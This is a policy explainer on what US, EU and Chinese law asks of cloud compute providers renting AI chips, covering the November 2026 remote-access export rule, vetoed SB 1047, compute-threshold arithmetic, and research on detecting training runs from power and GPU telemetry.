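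Providers could catch such a customer by sharing customer information, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Heim and Egan propose a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Each provider would enter the customers approaching the threshold, and a match would prompt a closer look. The method works only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers, so a developer with two convincing shell companies could still avoid detection.

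## What does the law require of compute providers today?

As of December 2026, the duties that US law places on compute providers come mainly from export control. Since 19 November, companies that supply or run data centres abroad have needed a licence before giving large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to companies from China and certain other countries. The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, and hardly at all on what it plans to build. None of the know-your-customer schemes researchers have proposed for compute providers is law in the United States.

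### Renting a chip was not exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of American technology that has both civilian and military uses. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export when a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it or obtain the code.

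The advice became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could no longer buy those chips without a licence, but it could generally still rent them from data centres in the United States or a third country.

Two presidents tried to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks, then moving on before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to also require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

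The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. It would have worked as follows:

- Providers would establish whether each customer was foreign. For foreign customers and their beneficial owners, they would collect names, addresses, contact details, payment sources and the internet addresses used to log in, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.
- Providers would make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any reseller that failed to.
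- Providers would certify to the department every year that their checks were in place.
- A provider that learned that a foreign customer was training a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks would have 15 days to report the customer and the training run.
- The department could ban or restrict accounts from particular countries or held by particular foreigners.

The training reports were the closest thing in the proposal to a duty based on danger, because whether a provider had to file one depended partly on what the model might be able to do, such as find weaknesses in software. But they covered only foreign customers, so a provider would not have had to report an American developer training an identical model.

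Under separate rules for domestic projects, Biden's order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs. Any company with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting eight-bit operations) had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The cluster requirement applied to compute providers, because they own many of the largest clusters, but they did not have to report who was using the clusters.

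President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the cluster reports and removed the instruction to require reports on foreign training runs. The 2021 order survived, so the department could still finalize the identity-check rule without a new law. It took comments on the proposed rule until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version. Nearly six years after the 2021 order, American providers still have no general duty to identify their foreign customers.

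### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. Unusually, BIS did not write the rule, which it credits to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in a press release (2026). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

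The rule restricts where advanced chips can go, but does not classify renting out a chip as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go to a data centre providing a significant amount of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under American arms embargoes. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) counts more than 20 countries on that list, including China, Iran and North Korea.

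If a data centre buys chips for local customers and takes on a Chinese customer a year later, its owner or operator must get a separate licence for the change of use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. In effect, the restriction still applies to the chip after it is sold, so an export rule can bind a provider that doesn't export anything.

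This approach appears to leave a large gap. A chip in a Virginia data centre has never left the United States, so there is no export or foreign transfer to license, and BIS describes the rule as covering "overseas data centers". The rule therefore seems to change nothing for a Chinese company that rents American chips in the United States. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

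In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. The authorities can infer that awareness when a company ignores facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning more. If a month-old company in Singapore orders 2,000 chips and a firm in Beijing pays the deposit, the data centre can't escape the rule by declining to ask who owns its customer. It would have a much better defence if the customer had supplied convincing false papers and nothing looked wrong.

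BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. This is the closest American law comes to a general know-your-customer duty for compute providers, although they only have to answer one question about the customer. Providers have a strong reason to take that question seriously, because a wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

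#### Existing customers and exemptions

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't get one must stop providing it or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine for a company that depends on buying each new generation.

The deadline also reverses guidance of 31 May 2026, in which BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activities that otherwise complied with the regulations. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", so companies that relied on the old guidance may well dispute them.

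The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A provider relying on this exemption has to know who its customer is and what the customer is doing. If a Chinese shopping company rents 3,000 chips for recommendations and later uses them to train a chatbot, the exemption no longer covers the work, but the provider may not find out.

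A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

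Early reports suggest the rule is already affecting business. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the announcement. It also reported that banks had put related loans on hold, and that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. These are one firm's figures for the first two weeks, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once licences arrive.

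#### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have extended licensing to most of the world and limited how much computing power many countries could import. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the limit as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much by committing to protect the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced controls on exporting the weights of advanced models (the numbers that training produces), including a "red flag" warning for companies that rent out computing infrastructure.

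BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The formal rescission abolishes the control on model weights and presumably the red flag as well. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, along with an exception for chip manufacturing. The government has thus replaced a plan to ration chips by country with a narrower plan to have providers abroad screen customers by nationality.

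#### Conditions attached to chip sales in China

Some data centres face more detailed requirements because of the export licences for their chips. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau, but attached conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures for preventing remote access by military and weapons users. The exporter must also list any intended remote users in countries that include Belarus, China and Cuba.

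A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s may therefore have to screen its customers for the American government's benefit, though most American cloud companies have no equivalent duty at home. The condition does concern harmful uses, but an American exporter has limited means of checking whether a Chinese company follows its stated procedures.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

BIS defines a significant amount of computing power as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's published speed for the H100 is 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so:

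1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A government figure from the previous administration supports this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the AI Diffusion Rule let exporters send a customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year with little formality. The White House equated that amount with about 1,700 advanced chips, or roughly 15,800 TPP each. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 333 would be enough.

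A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of the largest AI projects. At the efficiency that Heim and Egan assumed, it would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. But it can still produce a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, on chips that calculate about as fast as the H100. A cluster of 758 could supply that in about five months. V3 was among the strongest models available for download when it came out, so the threshold is low enough to affect serious developers.

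The threshold also differs from the one in Biden's order, which counted the total operations in a training run. A small cluster could eventually cross that threshold by running for long enough. TPP measures how much a group of chips can do each second, so a customer with 700 H100s could use them for years and stay below the limit, while a customer with 800 is above it from the start.

BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their work and copy data between them as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by putting 400 of a customer's chips in one building and 400 in the next. But a customer may still avoid it by splitting the same order between two unrelated companies.

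It is also unclear whether the computing power supplied to several small Chinese customers at one data centre is added together. Wiley's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster's to power supplied to "companies". If it is added together, eight unrelated Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would bring the data centre within the rule. Morrison Foerster lists the counting method as a key subject for comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

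### Shenzhen University and Megaspeed

One case that helps explain why the government acted is Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips through Amazon's cloud, which Reuters reported in August 2024. The university had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Reuters found similar requests from other Chinese institutions. Amazon said it complied with American law.

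Renting was not an export, so Amazon was probably right, and the case is weak evidence that it neglected a duty. But it is good evidence of how little a provider may check when it has no duty to. Journalists could identify the user from public procurement documents. Amazon may have known only the reseller, or it may have known about the university and seen no reason to object.

The November rule would probably not have changed the outcome. At the time, Amazon's list price for a server with eight H100s was about $98 an hour. The university's money would have paid for one such server for 12 days, or for a cluster above the new threshold for about three hours. If the machines were in the United States, the rule would not have applied. The 2024 proposal would have been more useful, because it covered small customers and made providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks.

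The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, involves far more money. American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to Stan. CyberScoop cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating the company. Nvidia said then that it had looked into the matter and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its chips.

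If the suspicions are correct, the compute provider was itself the means of evading the controls, so asking it to watch its customers would have achieved nothing. The next company in a position to notice was Nvidia, which was earning billions from the sales. Stan also reports that Nvidia's chief executive had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he acknowledged shortly before the rule came out. Few people would accept an inquiry by Nvidia as independent under these circumstances, though none of this proves that its inquiry was careless.

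Megaspeed may be part of a much larger problem. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Diversion on this scale would have involved many sellers, shippers and data centres, each with a chance to ask where the chips were going.

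The November rule addresses the Megaspeed case better than the Shenzhen University case. It requires licences for chips going to Singapore and makes both the exporter and the data centre responsible for checking who will use the chips. But it still works only if companies report their doubts about transactions they profit from, or investigators catch them when they don't.

### Other laws and proposals

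Most other AI laws and bills target developers. A company such as Google has duties under them because it builds models, and would have the same duties if it didn't rent out computing power.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act (US) | Passed by the House in January 2026, not law | Would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to restricted chips |
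| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act (US) | Bills | Main duties fall on developers |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Main duties fall on developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No commitment specific to renting out compute |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Nothing specific; it covers developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Nothing specific; it covers developers |
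| AI Act (EU) | Taking effect in stages | Nothing specific; it covers those who develop, sell or use AI systems |
| Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law (China) | In force since December 2022 | Verify the real identity of cloud customers |

The Remote Access Security Act would matter most to providers. It would change export law so that the government no longer had to tie controls to the movement of a chip, and the department could regulate a Chinese company's use of machines in Virginia. The House also passed a version in 2024, but it went no further. Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as "on the way" on 4 December 2026.

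The three proposals for regulating advanced AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Such a regulator might still need compute providers' help. If a developer refused its order to stop, the quickest remedy would be to order the provider to switch off the developer's rented machines. The provider would then be carrying out the regulator's decision, though its usage records might have informed that decision.

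The White House accord shows that this debate can overlook the companies that supply computing capacity. Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Google and SpaceX rent out computing capacity, but the group does not include Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave.

The EU's AI Act places many duties on "providers", a term it uses for companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission and manage the model's most serious risks, but the cloud company that rented it the chips has no matching duty. Other European laws do cover cloud companies. The NIS2 directive requires them to secure their own systems, and the Digital Services Act requires hosting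 companies, including cloud services, to alert the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. That duty applies only after a company comes across such information, and a reckless training run may not be a crime.

China has gone furthest in requiring identity checks. Its anti-fraud law requires companies that offer cloud services, server hosting and similar products to verify the real identity of every user. The purpose is to catch people who run telephone and internet scams. China's rules for generative AI, like those elsewhere, mainly cover companies that offer AI services to the public.

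### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature has come closer than any other in the US to giving compute providers duties tied to the scale of a domestic AI project. It passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill was mostly about developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

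The operator's duties would have applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", initially one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to identify the customer, record its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. Operators that broke these rules would have risked fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

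These duties would have applied to domestic and foreign customers alike. However, the bill didn't require the operator to decide whether a model was dangerous, or to confirm that the developer had followed the bill's safety requirements before starting. The operator had to be able to shut the customer down, but the bill didn't specify when it should. Operators would probably have kept useful records, but shut customers down only when someone else ordered them to.

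Newsom objected mainly to how the bill treated developers. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the bill's section on computing clusters. California's later law, SB 53, kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for developers but left out the bill's duties for companies that rent computers to them.

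### The customer's nationality and the project's danger

Two hypothetical customers show how the American rules work. If a Chinese weather company wants to use 800 H100s in a Malaysian data centre to improve its rainfall forecasts, the operator needs a licence. If an American startup with no safety staff wants to use 50,000 H100s in a Texas data centre to train a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, the provider needs no licence, and federal law does not require it to report the project or ask what it is for.

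A project's purpose matters in a few places. The November rule exempts recommender systems. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the weather company might well get its chips. Export law also forbids Americans to knowingly support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, and BIS said in May 2025 that this ban could cover helping to train AI models for them. But these provisions affect only foreign customers or uses that are already close to illegal.

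There is a reasonable case for rules based on identity. BIS justifies the November rule by pointing to dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it treats the customer's headquarters as a sign of who might cause them. A provider can look up a headquarters in a company register, and a court can check whether the provider got it right. No statute defines a dangerous training run, so a provider that had to recognise one would be guessing and might turn away any customer whose work looked unfamiliar.

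The rule has the same weakness as Egan and Heim's red flags, because a customer's nationality is very weak evidence of whether it is reckless. The provider has to notice when it needs a licence, but BIS judges the project when it decides whether to grant one. The provider needs no licence to serve an American customer, so current federal law doesn't require either the provider or BIS to judge that customer's project.

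## What can a provider see of a customer's AI work?

A law requiring compute providers to judge a customer's project would work only if providers could see enough of the project to judge it. Providers know who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, and they can probably tell a very large training run from a service that answers users' requests. They don't normally read the customer's code, data or model, so they have little direct evidence of what the model can do.

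### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon, Google and CoreWeave and conducted six interviews with commercial providers. They found that providers already collect most of the technical information a regulator might want, because they need it to send bills and keep the machines running.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? |
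|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, billing address, payment details, internet addresses used to log in | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Whole cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Individual machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Sometimes |
| Content | Code, training data, model weights | No |

A customer can give a false name or address, but it can hardly falsify the number of chips it rented, since the provider counts them itself. Network records help show which machines belong to the same job. If 500 machines constantly exchange data, they are probably working on one large task rather than separate small ones. Providers also measure the data that enters and leaves the cluster, and some charge for it.

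On an ordinary rented machine, the provider controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a computer among customers, and the hypervisor can read the memory of both the computer and its GPUs. The customer's content is therefore protected mostly by the provider's promise not to look at it unless the provider has to repair the service or obey a legal demand. A promise of this kind limited Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli Ministry of Defense.

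### Confidential computing

Confidential computing backs the promise with a technical barrier. The processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area, the trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever leaves it. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the design treats the hypervisor and the provider's own system administrators as untrusted. A GPU cannot offer this protection alone and needs an Intel or AMD central processor with matching features. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for an "attestation", a cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and has the protection switched on.

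An H100 running in its full confidential mode hides more than the content of a customer's work. It also disables its performance counters, which record how busy the different parts of the chip are. NVIDIA explains that an attacker could otherwise use the counters to work out what the customer is doing. The concern is realistic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Measurements that help an inspector check a customer's work can therefore also help someone steal the customer's model.

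Even in confidential mode, the provider can count the chips a customer uses and the hours they run, measure the power they draw and see how much encrypted data crosses the network. The provider also controls the command that turns this mode on, so it could decline to offer it to its largest customers. But developers want this mode because it helps protect valuable models from hackers and the provider's dishonest employees, and withholding it would conflict with the demand for stronger security at data centres that hold advanced models.

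Confidential computing might eventually let providers learn more about a customer's project. The customer could use the protected area to prove a single fact, such as that it had run a particular safety test or had not trained on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising but not yet proven in commercial use, and one method they described for checking training data still required the customer to share sensitive information. A provider also could not use the technique to investigate a customer who refused to cooperate.

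### How much computation did the customer use?

A provider can estimate the size of a job without reading any of its content:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Peak operations per second is the chip's maximum speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

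Suppose a developer wants to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation:

10²⁶ ÷ (3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million chip-hours ÷ 25,000 chips ≈ 2,778 hours, or about 116 days

The provider knows the number of chips and hours from its bills and can look up the chip's peak speed, but utilisation, the share of that speed the customer actually achieves, is harder to know. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model that took 370,000 H100-hours counted as 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies a utilisation of about 49%. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in one example. Depending on which figure is used, a run of 10²⁶ operations could take from 57 million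 to 82 million H100-hours.

These estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues wrote that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but by this formula such a cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so roughly 38,000 chips would be enough. The number format also matters, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A customer that trained entirely with 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in about half the time at the same utilisation, and the provider could not tell from the bill which format the customer had used.

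Providers can reduce this uncertainty by measuring activity on the chips. The operators of Perlmutter, a public supercomputer in California with about 7,000 GPUs, take readings from every GPU in use every ten seconds, and users cannot change the rate. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a month of these readings from 75,703 jobs. It estimated each chip's actual speed by multiplying its peak speed by the share of time its arithmetic units were active. The study's purpose was to find inefficient jobs, but a provider could add up the same estimates over time to calculate a customer's total computation.

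A provider estimating a customer's total computation would have to choose the right measure of chip use. The "GPU utilisation" figure in monitoring software is the share of time that a chip was running any program at all, so it can be 100% while the chip does little arithmetic. Using this figure in the estimate would greatly overstate the total.

Even an accurate total only sets an upper limit on the size of any one model, so it is more useful for checking what a developer has declared. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers in the EU may estimate their training computation from either hardware use or the model's design, and must keep a record of their method. The design method usually multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of small pieces of text it trains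 on, then by six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion pieces of text would therefore need about 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches another of the Commission's examples.

A provider normally doesn't know how many parameters a customer's model has or how much text it was trained on. But if a developer declared 10²⁵ operations after using enough chip-hours for 10²⁶, the provider would have good reason to ask what the remaining chip-hours were for. If a customer spreads its work across several providers, each one sees only its own share.

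### Was it training or inference?

Training and inference use chips differently. Inference only turns an input into an output. Training also works backwards from the output to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the output, and then updates the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, roughly once a second.

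Inference uses power less regularly than training because people send requests of different lengths at different times. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the problems AI causes for power systems, describes training runs that stay near full power for days or months but can fall towards 20–25% within seconds. It describes the variation in inference as random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference. Those measurements come from commercial facilities, but they compare average patterns and do not test whether anyone could identify an unknown job.

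A provider may be able to identify the largest projects without measuring power use. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network is much more likely than most to be training a large model. The provider could then check whether the chips stay steadily busy and how the machines communicate.

Researchers were classifying computing jobs automatically before the current debate began. Classifiers trained on the MIT SuperCloud dataset reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten types of model. The data came from a working research cluster, but the cluster was old and fairly small. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as 224 machines with two V100 GPUs each, recorded in 2021. Heim and colleagues also pointed out that researchers in this field had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, so the jobs were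 probably more uniform than real customers' work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had given false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Several experiments have since started to fill that gap, using measurements taken in different places.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the method closest to what a cloud company could do today. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine routine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, that Nvidia's chips produce without slowing down. The classifier first identifies whether a job is AI work, then whether it is training. The comparison jobs included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, which can also keep a GPU very busy.

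Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables and recorded the current ten million times a second. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights than during the rest of the training step. The speed of the chip's memory limits the update. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but trained the monitor only on the operator's declared work, in this case inference and idle time. The monitor raised an alarm at anything else. A provider could use the same approach to check whether a customer was doing what it had promised.

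A power meter on a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that two readings a second could be enough to detect the rhythm of a large training run.

| Study | Data | Result | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% of classifications correct | 3.06% of other work mistaken for training |
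| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% correct | 3% in the wrong category |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second periods containing training flagged | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute periods | False alarms in 1% of periods without the main training run |

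None of these experiments used real customers' work on a commercial cluster. Rahman and Tajdari rented cloud machines, but they ran their own jobs on no more than eight chips at a time. The model in Kimpson's experiment had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate their data centre partly because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The cloud companies already have this data, so they are best placed to find out how well these methods work. The classifiers also become less accurate when someone disguises training.

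Detection could be easier or harder at full scale. Kimpson and colleagues noted that the training rhythm changed the power use of a single busy A100 by only about 0.4%, while published measurements of large clusters show drops of around 30% as the chips exchange results. Larger runs should therefore be easier to spot. But one meter on a whole building cannot show which customer caused a pattern, or how large that customer's model is. A provider could partly avoid this problem by measuring each customer's machines separately.

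Small error rates can still produce many false alarms. If a provider applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 100 training jobs and 10,000 other jobs, at the published rates it would flag about 99 of the training jobs and about 306 of the others, so about three out of four warnings would be wrong. Checking only the largest customers would leave few enough false alarms for staff to investigate each one.

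A false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period would likewise mean nearly three false alarms a day at a single site. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from each whole day and had only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main training run. That seems sensible for runs that last months, where a day's delay matters little.

Honest customers can also set off alarms. The facility meter detects a regular rhythm, and a large batch of inference jobs may have one. When Kimpson fitted a monitor only to recordings of a chip generating text, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Any legitimate kind of work missing from the recordings could also cause false alarms, and customers often change their software.

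Training and inference also overlap. Developers now often improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. The model produces those attempts through inference, and the developer then trains on them. The experiments concentrated on simpler kinds of training, so a provider should be cautious about applying their accuracy figures to this kind.

### Why size is a poor guide to danger

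The formula gives the same answer whatever a model learns, so the size of a run reveals very little about what a developer is building. It does show that the developer has the resources to build something powerful. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that makes films or forecasts the weather, and the provider's records might look much like those for a model that can plan cyberattacks.

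A small job can also matter a great deal, because a developer can make an existing model more capable without another large training run. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains". One source is extra computation during inference, which lets a model reason for longer or try a problem many times and combine the results. One such technique let a model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as o3-mini, a much more expensive reasoning model from OpenAI.

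*Beyond Training* illustrates the possible scale of the effect with hypothetical figures. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation on each answer. A provider could miss the smaller training run because, on the assumptions used earlier, it would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, which is an unremarkable order for a large cloud company. The compute thresholds in current laws would not count the extra inference.

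Tools can make a model more capable without further training. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to software for reading and testing code, and was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Fine-tuning, a brief period of additional training on a narrower set of examples, can also have a large effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in the original training computation would have. A provider would see fine-tuning only as a brief job on a few machines, and the billing records would not show whether the examples came from customer-service calls or a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses.

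There is still good reason to treat training computation as a warning sign. Tools and longer reasoning work much better with a strong model, and many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the forefront, which took a great deal of computing power to train. Goemans and colleagues accept this but argue that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to reach dangerous abilities by adding tools and longer reasoning to them. Compute records therefore seem more useful for finding the few developers that might be first to create a new ability than for finding the many people who could use it later.

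### When the provider also hosts the model

Some cloud companies sell access to finished models as well as renting out machines. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, lets a customer send requests to models from several developers. Because the provider runs the model, it knows which model the customer is using, how many requests the customer sends and how long the answers are. The requests and answers also pass through the provider's systems, and its contracts and privacy policy determine whether it keeps them or lets anyone read them.

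Goemans and colleagues suggest that an automated system could scan some of this traffic and save records only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as an attempt to develop a pathogen. A sudden increase in inference could be a second warning. If both appeared together, the provider might be justified in looking at selected records, unless the use matched the known business of a verified customer. For example, a security company that regularly searches its clients' software for flaws might trigger both warnings, but its business would explain them.

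Heavy inference alone is a weak signal of harmful use, because legitimate AI agents can also work for hours and generate huge numbers of requests. Goemans and colleagues doubt that harmful projects will necessarily use enough computation to stand out. The provider may also see only part of what an agent does. If the customer runs the agent's tools on its own computers, the provider sees a request for code but not whether the customer used that code to test its own network or to attack someone else's.

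A provider loses this closer view when a customer rents hardware and installs its own model. It can then see only chip-hours, network traffic and power use. Checking content might then require better confidential computing, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially workable. Developers that train new models usually rent hardware this way, so a provider tends to know least about a model's abilities while it is still in development.

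## Would monitoring customers make cloud companies an arm of state surveillance?

Proposals for monitoring AI developers ask compute providers to watch the same customers whose data they have promised to protect. The two jobs conflict because if a provider logs a customer's work in detail for a safety regulator, the police or an intelligence agency can demand the log too. Carriers mostly complied with such requests in the past. American constitutional law protects the contents of a customer's files much better than the provider's billing records. Foreign-intelligence law is less protective, and in 2024 Congress made it harder for data-centre companies to refuse to help.

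### When records held by a company lose protection

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may grant only if the search has a fair chance of finding that evidence. But under the "third-party doctrine", obtaining information that a person has voluntarily given to a company often doesn't count as a search and so doesn't require a warrant.

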